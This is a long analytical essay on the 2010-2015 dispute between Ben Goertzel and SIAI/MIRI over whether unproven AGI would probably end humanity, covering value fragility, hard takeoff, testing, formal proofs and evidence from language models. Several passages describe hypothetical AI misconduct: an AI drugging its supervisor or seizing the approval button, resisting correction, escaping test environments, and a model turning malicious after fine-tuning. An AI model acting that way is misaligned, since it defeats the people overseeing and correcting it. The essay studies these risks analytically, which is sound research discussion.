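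A small mistake does more harm if the AI has more control. Suppose people value two goods, *x* and *y*, the worth of any combination is √(xy), and there are 100 units of resources to divide between them. The best division is 50 each, which is worth 50. An AI that maximizes only *x* and can move just 10 units will change the division to 60 and 40, which is worth about 49. Its builders would see a loss of about 2 per cent and might reasonably be satisfied. If the same AI later controls all 100 units, it will put them all into *x*, and the result will be worth nothing.

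Fragility extends the danger from careless builders to careful ones, because even a careful team might make a mistake small enough to pass every test while the AI is weak. But the example also suggests remedies other than a proof, such as limiting how much the AI can change or making sure people can still correct it.

### A worthless future with people in it

None of this shows that the AI would kill anyone. Yudkowsky said that if things go right, the future looks like a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. He feared a dull and pointless future. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* gives the example of a poorly constructed AGI that turns people into "blobs of perpetual orgasm". People would lose nearly everything worth having, but they might not go extinct.

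An AI may need far fewer of our values to let us live than to make a good future. In the example with 100 values, suppose human survival depends on only three, including concern for the people who already exist. The team then has about an 86 per cent chance of capturing all three, even if its chance of creating a worthwhile future is 0.6 per cent. The figures are invented, and an AI might protect people in a form they would hate, but the example shows that a good future can be fragile even when extinction is unlikely.

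Yudkowsky later distinguished the problem of giving an AI exact human values from the problem of keeping it from killing everyone. In his essay on AGI ruin, he wrote that he meant the second when he called alignment lethally difficult, because with current techniques even getting an AI not to "disassemble literally everyone" was too much to ask. The fragility of human values can't be the main argument for this much stronger claim about danger, since sparing people requires much less than a complete copy of those values.

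How a future looks is also a poor guide to how good it is. The LessWrong post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* accepts that human values are complex but argues that they could still lead to a simple future. For example, a civilisation might satisfy most of its values with a few planets and then use the rest of the universe for the one value that always benefits from more resources. Most of that universe would look monotonous, even though the civilisation had neglected none of its values.

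### Goertzel on human value

Goertzel doubted that human value was particularly fragile and considered it fairly robust. In his view, it had changed a great deal over history, already took many forms, and would probably keep changing along with AGI and other technologies.

In Ben Goertzel's reconstruction of SIAI's argument, one premise was that human values are fragile, so an AGI with a roughly human-like value system was likely to "rapidly diverge" into something with little or no respect for them. A LessWrong commenter objected that the main problem was giving a machine a roughly human-like value system in the first place. The commenter thought most AGI programmers underestimated this difficulty and went for "hacky" solutions.

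The complaint is fair, because the claim that values are hard to specify is about the machine's first set of values, while the claim that they drift is about later changes to them. SIAI was fairly hopeful about drift, since it expected most goals to survive self-modification. Goertzel's argument from history addresses only the claim about drift. People's values have changed for thousands of years without becoming worthless, but people have always judged each change by standards that their human brains supply. An AI with a slightly wrong copy of human values might lack those standards.

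But Goertzel understood that values are hard to specify. He described human value as "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting", and thought that people grasp it mainly through empathy and experience and cannot put it into words. He took this as a reason to teach an AGI by living with it instead of writing it a specification. The same commenter was puzzled that he presented the difficulty of specifying values almost as a counterpoint to Yudkowsky, who gave it as a reason for extra care.

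The best reply to this plan came from another LessWrong reader, who argued that what you can teach a mind depends on how it is built. A tiger may bite off its keeper's arm because it is hungry, even after years of care. A child learns kindness with the help of an inborn desire for social acceptance. Goertzel might have managed to build something similar into his artificial toddlers, but he would have had to, because good teaching alone would not have been enough.

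### What language models changed

For years, nobody could test these arguments on a machine that understood ordinary language. That changed with models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which usually do what people mean even if the instructions are vague. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger should now consider alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend) easier than they had thought.

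Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected a powerful AI to understand human values, and had always seen getting the AI to care about them as a further problem. But he thought MIRI had also expected trouble with an intermediate task, producing a usable function that rates how good any outcome is. Understanding alone doesn't provide such a function, because an AI that understands human values might lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 came close to providing one, since people could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's.

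Barnett had good evidence that MIRI expected this to be hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and explained that Mickey's instructions had left out other things he cared about. Barnett did not expect AIs in the near future to fail dramatically at such a task.

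Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that at no time since 1996 had he expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what humans approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting a target into an AI's preferences, and that complexity matters because a complicated target is harder to get in. Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of thinking a superintelligence wouldn't understand people, and that his post said so several times.

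Other commenters identified the real disagreement. One suggested that complexity had mattered because nobody could hit such a small target by chance, but that builders could now describe the target briefly by telling the AI to ask GPT what is good. Another objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as brief and obviously doesn't solve alignment. A third thought the comparison was poor because a person on the phone is slower than the AI and can't take in everything it knows, while a language model could be part of the AI itself.

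Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could simply attach such a function to an AI. The function has to exist physically, for instance as a person who presses a button when things go well, and the AI might drug the person or seize the button. Barnett expected that people could supervise AIs without being fooled, because evaluating an answer tends to be easier than producing one.

The older texts support Barnett on what Yudkowsky had found difficult. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem of Friendly AI was "one of communication", and that no training data could fully convey a category like "good". Given that view, he should have counted it as good news that GPT-4 learned so much of the category from training data. But the texts also show that he had never thought communication was enough. He had told Hibbard in 2006 that an AI doesn't read its code and correct it. GPT-4's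 sensible answers to familiar questions also don't show how it would classify something as new as a molecular smiley face.

MIRI had misjudged the order in which AI would gain its abilities. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised someone else's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. Yudkowsky thought that language models slightly improved the odds, but he considered the success of deep learning very bad news overall, because nobody understands how the resulting systems work internally.

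The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that the order matters because builders can use an AI's understanding only if it comes before the AI is too powerful to control. Current AIs learn very early what people mean by honesty or harmlessness. He thinks this early understanding makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives, though an AI could understand them without caring about them. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training to natural selection, which failed to make people care about spreading their genes. Carlsmith replies that natural selection had no way to aim people directly at that goal.

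It is also unclear what it would mean for a language model to care. One commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Another was willing to grant that current models do care about our preferences, but said the problem had always been to make powerful AIs care *robustly*. This commenter would become more optimistic if developers could make models that users can't trick into breaking their rules, without relying on input or output filters.

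Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a model's understanding of human values does not determine how it behaves. Owain Evans's model became malicious after learning to write insecure code, and this training seems unlikely to have made it forget what people consider harmful. The change looks more like the drift in Goertzel's version of the argument than a difficulty in specifying values.

OpenAI's training of models in beneficial traits and Richard Qi's experiment with Claude are more encouraging for careful builders, since they show that good behaviour can spread and sometimes survives bad training. But none of these models could remake the world, and Yudkowsky's smile-counting AI also behaves well until it is able to. Hibbard and Yudkowsky would both have predicted good behaviour at this stage.

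## The claim that any AGI without proven friendliness would probably end humanity

If human values are fragile, even careful builders could create an AGI that ruins the future. The no-proof claim, that they probably would kill everyone without a proof of friendliness, needs four more premises. The first is that a hard takeoff is likely, because otherwise people would have time to notice a fault and correct it. The others are that testing before the takeoff cannot reveal the fault, that small errors add up as the AI repeatedly changes itself, and that only a proof is reliable enough to prevent this.

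### How suddenly an AI could take off

In his chapter on AI risk, Yudkowsky compared a self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction sustains itself if *k*, the average number of further splits that each split causes, is at least 1, and otherwise dies out. The physicists added graphite and uranium one layer at a time, and Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. They finished the 57th, slowly withdrew the control rods the next day, and the reaction began to sustain itself.

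An AI's improvements might work in the same way, with each one making others possible. If each improvement leads to *k* further ones on average, and *k* is less than 1, a single improvement produces a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

Yudkowsky contrasted values of 0.9994 and 1.0006. At 0.9994, progress stops after about 1,667 improvements. At 1.0006, it can continue without limit.

So years of slow progress could end in a sudden takeoff. But the comparison doesn't show that AI's *k* would ever exceed 1, or that it would stay above 1 once the AI had used up the easy improvements. Yudkowsky thought a sudden large leap was probable, and in 2001 he had already called a very rapid takeoff the most likely scenario. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he treated the returns an AI would get from reinvesting its intelligence as an open question, and proposed that each side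 write down its growth curve so that historical evidence could count against it.

In the IEET version of his essay, Goertzel accepted that a hard takeoff was possible but did not know how to estimate the odds. He expected AI to approach the level of intelligence needed for one fairly gradually. A gradual approach alone doesn't rule out a hard takeoff, since Fermi's reactor also approached its threshold gradually. But Fermi's team had a theory that predicted the threshold, measured the radiation at every step, and paused when an emergency rod shut the reactor down. Goertzel had no such theory of AGI, although he hoped to develop one before he needed it.

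The economist Robin Hanson objected mainly to the idea of a local takeoff. He doubted that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) debated this at book length in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson argued that innovations sometimes set off storms of mutual improvement, but that these usually run out quickly, and that history contains at most three large ones.

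If Hanson is right, many AIs will improve at roughly the same time, and one team's mistake is much less likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky largely agreed that this would follow. He wrote in his chapter that if AI made no sharp jumps, it might be enough for most AIs to be Friendly, because researchers would copy one another's successes and laws could penalise the careless. The demand that the first AGI be Friendly therefore depends on a hard takeoff.

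An intelligence explosion need not be that fast. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described it as a chain of events leading "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity. A five-year rise might fit this description and still leave people time to correct some mistakes.

### What testing could miss

One LessWrong reader defended SIAI by comparing AGI to ordinary software. Untested parts of programs nearly always have bugs, so an untested AGI will probably have bugs in the parts meant to keep it from killing people. Another reader asked whether the AGI could fix its own bugs. The first reader replied by asking who would fix the bugs in its bug-fixing, and how anyone could be sure that the AGI and its makers meant the same thing by "bug".

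This is a good argument against skipping the tests, but it doesn't show that tests would fail. Also, most bugs make a program crash or give useless answers. The no-proof claim depends on faults that change an AGI's goals without making it less intelligent. Yudkowsky's smile-counting AI has such a fault, but we don't know how common these faults would be.

Testing also has limits. MIRI (2014) quoted a warning that as autonomous systems respond to more of their surroundings, testers can no longer try every state and input. Calling such a system "safe" then means only that it has appeared safe so far. A 2010 US Air Force report said that only systems with fairly little autonomy could get certified because suitable verification methods were lacking. MIRI thought that an AI acting on its own in arbitrary domains would be particularly hard to verify. That is very plausible, but people rely on many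 systems that nobody could test exhaustively, and few of them are deadly.

Goertzel wanted to learn from early AGIs, letting experiment and theory develop together as they have in science for centuries. A LessWrong commenter replied that slow, badly understood AGIs would be no help in building a Friendly one, because nobody can debug a system without an accurate idea of what it should do. This seems too strong, since people can often see that a program is misbehaving before they can define good behaviour. Yudkowsky and colleagues themselves expected that learning how to reduce the risks would become easier as advanced AI got closer.

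Developers have since learned a good deal about how training goes wrong by studying several generations of language models. This supports Goertzel's expectation that there would be time to learn. It is less clear whether the lessons will still apply to an AI that can resist correction.

In 2001, Yudkowsky had suggested a precaution for an AI approaching takeoff. In his example, a primitive self-improving program normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, and the programmers regularly approve them. If 50,000 pile up without approval, the program stops improving itself, and at 51,000 it saves its state and shuts down. He thought a simple version of this counter would provide 90 per cent of the possible functionality for 10 per cent of the effort. It would not catch an AI that took off within the first 50,000 improvements, or one whose improvements became much better instead of more numerous.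 He would still be "dreadfully nervous" about holding a capable AI at this stage, but he thought the counter was worth having even without proof that it would work.

### A million changes in a row

SIAI's best argument for proof is about self-modification. If each change an AI makes to itself has an independent chance *p* of ruining its goals, the chance that the goals survive *n* changes is

(1 − p)ⁿ

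SIAI's 2010 statement mentions a million changes. If *p* is one in a million, the goals have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. For a 99 per cent chance, *p* would have to be about one in 100 million. Testing can hardly establish a rate that low, because a team would need some 300 million independent trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of it.

A proof avoids this accumulation of risk. In a 2005 mailing-list comment, Yudkowsky explained that proofs aren't certain, since the axioms might be inconsistent, but that if they are consistent, a proof of 10,000 steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the proof system is faulty, that risk stays at 5 per cent whether the AI makes ten changes or a million.

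The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that every change is equally risky. One LessWrong commenter expected an AI to design a successor and spend time checking that it had the same values before handing over control. A more capable AI might also be better at checking. If the first change has a one in 1,000 chance of ruining the AI's goals, and each later change is 1 per cent less risky than the one before, the total risk stays below 10 per cent however many changes follow. The AI might also be able to undo some mistakes. So a constant error rate is dangerous over a long series of changes, but proof is one of several ways to reduce that danger.

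In his chapter, Yudkowsky described how engineers can verify a chip with 155 million transistors. They choose the intermediate steps of a proof, a complicated program fills in the details, and a simple program checks every step. He suggested that an AI might combine these abilities when rewriting its own code, and called this "one way" it might remain knowably stable in its goals. He didn't explore the idea in detail or say it was the only way.

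MIRI later found a difficulty in this plan. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that reasons in such a system therefore cannot simply prove that it should trust a successor that reasons in the same system. Yudkowsky thought the problem worth studying because it was precise enough for researchers to see whether a solution worked, but he was not certain that solving it would bring Friendly AI any closer.

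### What SIAI wanted to prove

A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions, so Goertzel had to guess what "provably non-dangerous AGI" meant. In his IEET essay, he suggested an AGI whose safety follows from mathematical arguments together with assumptions that some responsible party, such as the great majority of scientists or SIAI itself, thinks reasonable. On this reading, the builders would have to prove that their AGI won't do serious harm.

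In its 2010 statement, SIAI had a more modest aim. It hoped for guarantees about an AI's motives, not about the outcome. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought this feasible because the chip that runs the code is almost perfectly predictable, while the outside world is not. An AI can also learn from a failed tactic and try another, but it may not get a second chance after a disastrous change to its own goals.

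As a theoretical example, they cited Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, which make provably optimal improvements to themselves under certain assumptions. They also listed a route to safe AI that might not involve a proof. Researchers could try to emulate the brains of particular people whose motives they knew, and steer the emulations' development in a positive direction.

The statement's warning that many designs "could cause human extinction" is much weaker than the claim that any AGI without proven friendliness would probably end humanity. If 30 per cent of carefully built but unproven AGIs were lethal, the warning would be true but the stronger claim would be false.

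SIAI's successor, MIRI, later tried to correct the impression that it wanted a proof of safety. Luke Muehlhauser's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) drew on the history of cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system was as hard as factoring a very large number, so people called the system provably secure. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice.

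Other attackers have broken encryption by measuring a computer's power consumption, which security proofs usually leave out. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 researchers published a "provably secure" signature scheme, but its four-page proof contained an error, and two years later others showed how to break the scheme easily.

Muehlhauser concluded that nobody could ever build a provably friendly AGI in the strongest sense, because the formal definition of friendliness might leave something out and the reasoning might contain a mistake. He thought friendliness would be even harder to define than security because it involves a lot of philosophy, at which people are "notoriously bad". MIRI's staff therefore tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly". They did not necessarily expect to verify an entire AGI, and suggested that early systems might have a top control layer designed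 for proofs, with the rest left unproven.

### How close Yudkowsky came to the no-proof claim

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky told designers to make the conservative engineering assumption that they would have to "get it right the first time", without any errors they couldn't recover from. An accountant planning a toll bridge is conservative to expect half the forecast traffic, but an engineer is conservative to expect ten times as much. By the engineer's standard, he advised designers not to count on being able to know for certain that an AI was Friendly. He thought programmer error was nearly certain, and wanted an AI that could recover from its makers' mistakes. He was asking for wide safety margins, which builders could achieve without a formal proof or fail to achieve even with one.

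Some of Yudkowsky's shorter remarks went much further. He once wrote that "if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die", and added that he would otherwise be working for Goertzel. The remark is about one company and does not mention proof, but it gave Goertzel an excellent reason to think Yudkowsky expected Goertzel's careful but unproven AGI to kill everyone.

Muehlhauser at first could not find Yudkowsky using the phrase "provably friendly". A reader then sent him several similar passages, which MIRI added to the post in October 2014. In October 2008, Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining the term. In December 2008, he described programmers with deep insight into intelligence who create a mind able to make "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications". He called this the only way he could see to aim precisely enough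 to create a Friendly AI.

That comes close to the no-proof claim, and Yudkowsky wrote it before Goertzel's essay. If only proofs about self-modification can lead to a Friendly AI, and a powerful unfriendly AI would kill everyone, then a powerful AI without such proofs would too. But "the only way I can see" describes what Yudkowsky had thought of by 2008, and isn't an argument that other ways are impossible.

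Yudkowsky made his clearest statement of the claim in 2012, in a reply to the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky. He said he had repeatedly explained that proving an AI's self-modification stable does not guarantee safety. An AI with such a proof might work, he said, but for those who try to get by with no proofs at all, "doom is guaranteed". He also complained about being caricatured as someone who flees from life's uncertainty into mathematics, and thought Goertzel might have invented the caricature. In 2013 Muehlhauser said nearly the same thing: "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work."

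Goertzel did not invent the no-proof claim, and his "highly likely" was milder than the later statements. But he was mistaken about what SIAI wanted to prove. Yudkowsky thought safety depended less on having a proof than on proving the right thing, and that most goals that look good at first glance would kill everyone even if they were proven stable. Neither Yudkowsky nor Muehlhauser gave an argument strong enough to justify "guaranteed" or "definitely". The argument that errors accumulate comes closest, but its strength depends on how risky each change is.

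Yudkowsky also says in the reply to Karnofsky that he would be "pretty relaxed about the outcome" if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and faced no penalty for wrong guesses. This suggests that his pessimism came largely from the lack of time and second chances, more than from the lack of a proof, and that builders who had both time and second chances might not need one.

Some LessWrong readers did not trust MIRI's clarifications. When a MIRI staff member denied that it had ever claimed to be working on "provably Friendly AI", one critic replied that MIRI had kept its research programme but changed its reasons for it. The staff member said that logic was useful for building simple models of new problems, and that testing required more knowledge of the target system than anyone had of AGI. This is a sensible reason to study proofs first, but it also implies that testing will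 become more useful as people learn more about AGI, which is roughly what Goertzel had said.

### Proof as a standard, and caution at low odds

Someone can want proofs without thinking that disaster is likely in their absence, because a system can be safe without being guaranteed safe. *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), on Omohundro's website, recommends proofs as the best current technique for guaranteeing that a system is safe. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls proof the only path that *guarantees* safe and controlled AGI.

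Yudkowsky pointed out in 2001 that extreme caution doesn't require a high probability of disaster. By strict arithmetic, he wrote, a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI that decides humanity's future should count as much as the certainty of one that only controls traffic. He also recalled that physicists on the Manhattan Project had considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The odds were allegedly three in a million, but they still wrote a paper to rule it out. This is a good argument for checking an AGI very carefully, but not for thinking that an unchecked one would probably kill us.

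The difference affects what builders should do. If disaster is certain without a proof, lesser safeguards are a waste of time. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, an essay about SIAI's strategy, argues for working on them anyway. It warns that people are overconfident, so an intuitive estimate of 99 per cent means about 70 per cent. If the true risk is 70 per cent, imperfect safeguards could reduce it a lot, and researchers can develop them alongside the theory.

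### Whether anyone could prove it

In his IEET essay, Goertzel also doubted that provably safe AGI was feasible. He argued that a proof would apply to a mathematical model of a computer, and that a new theory of physics might make it irrelevant to real computers, since scientists sometimes radically revise physical laws. He added that no proof could rule out aliens who might be waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before coming to eat us.

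The aliens are also a problem for Goertzel's own plan, so they aren't an argument against proof in particular. The point about physics is partly right. A new theory of gravity probably wouldn't stop today's chips from multiplying correctly, but the attackers who measured power consumption didn't need new physics. They used ordinary facts that the proofs had left out, and a superintelligent AI might find many more.

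Goertzel's objection about goals is harder to answer. Even if somebody proved that a certain kind of AGI will always pursue goal *G*, we might not know how to turn "safety" or "Friendliness" into a precise *G*. Muehlhauser agreed that this was the hard part. Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky that the difficulty is large but finite, because the human brain's complexity is finite. Yudkowsky and colleagues had also suggested that an AI could learn human values by watching people, asking them questions and scanning their brains. Builders might then have to prove only that the AI keeps learning in the right way, but they would still need to define "the right way" precisely, so part of the problem would remain.

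The last objection is that a proof would require too much computing power. Goertzel had sketched GOLEM, a design meant to let an AI radically improve itself while keeping its original goals. He thought GOLEM was a possible path to provably safe AGI, and a more promising one than anything SIAI had published, but far too inefficient to build. He strongly suspected that any AGI with realistic resources would have to be somewhat unpredictable.

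SIAI replied that we can often predict where something is heading without predicting each step. Yudkowsky gave the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. The example shows that an AI's actions could be unpredictable while its goal stays the same, but not that builders can find the goal in a system they only partly understand or prove that the goal will last.

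LessWrong readers discussed how reliable such a proof would be. One thought that proofs about ordinary algorithms fail less often than proofs about encryption because algorithms are easier to test and their correctness is easier to define. Friendliness seemed even harder to test and define than secure encryption. A team might therefore prove its AGI safe, turn it on, and then discover a mistake in the proof or in its definition of safety.

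None of these objections refutes the no-proof claim. If AGI is deadly without a proof, and proof is impossible, then nobody should build AGI. Goertzel needed his other arguments, about takeoff and about learning from early systems, to justify building it. His objections to proof still matter for choosing a research strategy, since they suggest that a proof could never arrive, however long researchers wait.

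### What machine-checked proofs cover now

Formal proofs take much less work with AI. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify the operating system kernel seL4. AI models can now write many of the steps of a proof, and a simple program can check that each step is valid.

This partly fulfils a prediction Tegmark and Omohundro made in 2023 and, at least for ordinary software, weakens Goertzel's case that proofs take too many resources. Tegmark and Omohundro expected advanced AI to make provably safe AGI feasible fairly soon by automating formal verification and mechanistic interpretability (working out how a trained neural network produces its results).

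Proofs about software concern precise properties, such as never crashing with a memory error. "Does not harm people" is far vaguer, and the relevant part of a modern AI is a huge network of learned numbers rather than code that somebody wrote to do a particular thing. A proof that the surrounding software never crashes would reveal very little about the network's goals. Verified software could still be useful against a dangerous AI, for example by making it harder for the AI to break out of a test environment.

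One way to connect proofs to the world is to state their assumptions about it explicitly. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, described a research area at ARIA, a British funding agency, that combines mathematical proofs with scientific models of the world. He wrote that this "may be the answer" to how to get the benefits of AI without the harm. The method could reduce the danger that Goertzel saw in relying on physics, because scientists could examine and improve the model, but errors in the model could still make a proof's conclusions wrong about the world.

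### The 2025 book

By the time proofs became easy to produce, Yudkowsky was making a different claim. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy for MIRI, "death with dignity", ostensibly as an April Fool's joke. He wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard.

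In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone will die. For the systems it covers, this claim is at least as pessimistic as the no-proof claim, and it also applies to careful builders. But it no longer depends on whether they have a proof of friendliness.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, is that developers can train an AI to behave in almost any way they like, but will almost certainly fail to give it inner drives that stay good for people outside the training environment. An AI with more power than it had in training might find that it can meet its goal best by drugging people so that they look happy. It might also have acquired a strange preference that nobody could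 have foreseen, just as evolution gave people a taste for sugar and they went on to invent sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy.

This argument doesn't depend on a million self-modifications, because the fault is already there when training ends, even if the AI never changes its own code. It still depends on the AI being powerful enough to defeat everyone and on training reliably producing bad drives.

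The new condition is also easier to meet in one respect. Suppose researchers learned to read an AI's goals and shape them reliably, but could not prove anything about the result. The no-proof claim implies their AGI would still probably kill everyone. The 2025 book's claim would not apply, because the researchers would no longer be working with anything like current understanding.

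## How the two sides answered different claims, 2010 to 2015

Goertzel's version of SIAI's argument had four premises: few possible minds would be friendly to humans, human value is fragile, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and a takeoff is highly likely to end badly unless it starts from a provably Friendly design.

He thought the argument made sense for anyone who accepted these premises. But when he combined them in his IEET essay, he added a step that none of them contains, moving from a claim about possible minds to a forecast about a machine that somebody builds. He wrote that the takeoff would probably lead to an AGI with an architecture "drawn from the vast majority of mind-architectures" that are too poorly suited to human values for people to survive.

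The conclusion follows without this step, since the fourth premise is already that an unproven design will very probably turn out badly. The step matters as a reason to believe that premise. Without it, only the fragility of human value explains why a carefully made AGI would be so likely to go wrong.

### Arguing without random minds

SIAI's defenders didn't rely on the idea of randomly chosen minds either. In the comments on the 2012 dialogue between Muehlhauser and Goertzel, one reader argued in four steps. A hard takeoff quickly gives an AI godlike power. Its goals become permanent once it understands itself well enough to rewrite its own code. If those goals leave out anything important to people, the results will be horrible. And an AI won't acquire human values unless someone programs them in precisely. The reader thought only the takeoff was really speculative.

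Someone pointed out that Goertzel doubted the last step, because he wasn't working on random AIs. The first reader answered that if Goertzel expected his AI to end up with exactly the right goals, he was working on Friendly AI, and any remaining disagreement was technical, not about the Scary Idea.

This makes agreement too easy, because if Friendly AI means any AGI whose builders succeed in giving it good goals, then "only Friendly AI is safe" is true almost by definition, and builders can't learn from it whether they need a proof. Another participant saw this problem and suggested that for Goertzel, the Scary Idea included a demand for a far more precise understanding of the AI's goals.

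Many supporters still relied on the argument about random minds. Earlier in 2010, Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, had asked for the evidence behind the institute's views in a post called *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* A donor who had covered more than 3 per cent of the institute's costs that year replied that randomly chosen matter is more likely to form useless clumps than a laptop, and that unfriendly AI is likewise the probable default. The comparison undermines the donor's argument, because laptops are made in factories rather than formed from random matter.

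### What the LessWrong replies defended

Several replies to Goertzel's October essay were reasonable arguments for a claim he hadn't attacked. For example, the comparison with untested software supports the careless-builder claim, but Goertzel's plan consisted largely of testing. When someone suggested a "controlled ascent", the answer was to ask how that could be the default case if the builders were explicitly taking precautions. If the default case excludes builders who take precautions, "unfriendly by default" doesn't apply to Goertzel's project.

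Other replies were about possible minds, such as the objection that mind design space contains every mix of intelligence and empathy. Another commenter went further than Goertzel and claimed that intelligence beyond a certain point *requires* empathy. Someone replied by citing human psychopaths, who seem to do all right even though everybody else tries to detect and stop them. Psychopaths are a good counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires empathy, but Goertzel had suggested only a tendency, and his project depended on the minds he could build and raise.

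The commenter who saw a continuous spectrum between hoping for the best and waiting for a formal proof did address the no-proof claim, but also thought that AI researchers published everything and took no safety precautions, which was "definitely not good". Someone can consistently worry about careless builders and doubt that careful ones need a proof, but this position is hard to express in a debate about whether a single Scary Idea is true.

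Some readers defended none of the three claims and argued that even a small risk of extinction was enough reason for concern. One cited Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist who had studied how to weigh extreme disasters such as runaway climate change. Weitzman's "Dismal Theorem" says that when people are unsure of the probabilities themselves, averaging over all the probability distributions that might be correct can make extreme outcomes so likely that the expected loss is infinite.

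Another reader called the uncertainty a red herring, arguing that small risks of extinction dominate the calculation because future generations count for so much in it, and that effort spent on one such risk isn't available for the others. Neither side's argument depended on whether an unproven AGI would *probably* kill everyone.

At least one commenter acknowledged the change of subject. This person had written that expecting a superintelligence to serve our specific values meant favouring one guess without evidence, and that the Scary Idea was only that something else would most likely happen. Another reader replied that Goertzel had written about the end of the human race. The first commenter agreed that their own claim differed from Goertzel's, but said it was the aspect of the Scary Idea they had been discussing.

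### "Different from the Scary Idea"

The clearest case of two people meaning different things by the "Scary Idea" is the exchange about hasty builders. Goertzel thought someone might rush to build a superhuman AGI that "then does bad things of its own volition", but he called this risk "different from the Scary Idea". A LessWrong commenter had always considered it part of the idea.

Goertzel and the commenter were each right about their own version of the claim. In an essay against SIAI's position, Goertzel had conceded that a hastily built AGI could be dangerous even if nobody directed it to do harm. That is very close to the careless-builder claim, though he didn't accept the whole claim because he didn't say how likely such harm was. He could call this different from the idea he was rejecting, which was that an AGI like his own, carefully built but unproven, would probably kill everyone.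 The commenter was thinking of everybody who might build an AGI, including the worst of them.

If they had noticed this, they could have discussed whether Goertzel's work made hasty building more likely. OpenCog was open-source, so someone else could take the code and skip the studying Goertzel planned. Another LessWrong reader did imagine an AGI whose creators publish its source code or let someone steal it. Anyone who spent less time than Goertzel checking each new version could then overtake him.

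This objection doesn't depend on random minds, and it would hold even if Goertzel's own AGI were safe. His essay has no detailed answer to it. He wrote that people must think hard about such risks and protect against them as necessary, and that other advanced technologies carried similar risks.

### Whether the argument already existed

Goertzel had offered to revise his essay if anyone sent him a link to a clear argument for the Scary Idea. One LessWrong reader found it odd that Goertzel had needed to construct the argument himself, because his version completely matched what the reader had seen on the site. Another was shocked that somebody so intelligent, who had surely read the relevant posts, wanted every detail spelled out. A third replied that if nobody could produce a single link, writing up the argument should be an obvious priority for SIAI.

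Someone did recommend a two-page conference paper from that year as a summary of why AGI *can* be a risk to humanity's existence. But Goertzel already agreed that it could be, and wanted an argument that it probably would be.

He described how these conversations typically went. A supporter of SIAI tells him that a human-level AGI made with OpenCog, without a provably Friendly design, will almost surely kill everyone. When he asks why, the supporter says that the argument is really complex but that he would understand it if he read LessWrong. He says he has read it and asks for a systematic presentation. The supporter replies that there isn't one because nobody who knows the argument has had time to write it.

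Kruel's experience was similar. His earlier post compared SIAI's reasoning to a castle in the air, because its estimates supported one another but had no firm basis. Yudkowsky, who was busy preparing for the Singularity Summit, answered with a reading list that included his debate with Hanson about takeoff. He also told Kruel that most of SIAI's predictions were "antipredictions", claims that sound bold but only reject someone else's narrow guess.

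The idea of an antiprediction helps explain why the two sides disagreed about whether an argument existed. If friendliness is the narrow guess, then anyone who expects it has to give evidence, and SIAI needs only to answer bad reasons for expecting it. This is sensible for a mind about which nobody knows anything, but it is less clear that friendliness is the narrower guess when the builders are trying to make a friendly machine. Goertzel had a fair point in thinking that people who told him his work would kill everyone should supply the evidence.

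On 1 November 2010, three days after Goertzel's essay, Kruel asked for much more in *What I would like the SIAI to publish*. He wanted the institute to state, concisely and mathematically, the procedure by which it had made Friendly AI its top priority, and to give its probabilities and explain how it had arrived at them. He listed what the calculation should cover, including other threats to humanity, the harm that slower AI research might do, the chance of gradual development, and most AI scientists' disagreement. He offered as models Hanson's estimate for the argument that we live in a simulation and two economists' case for deflecting asteroids.

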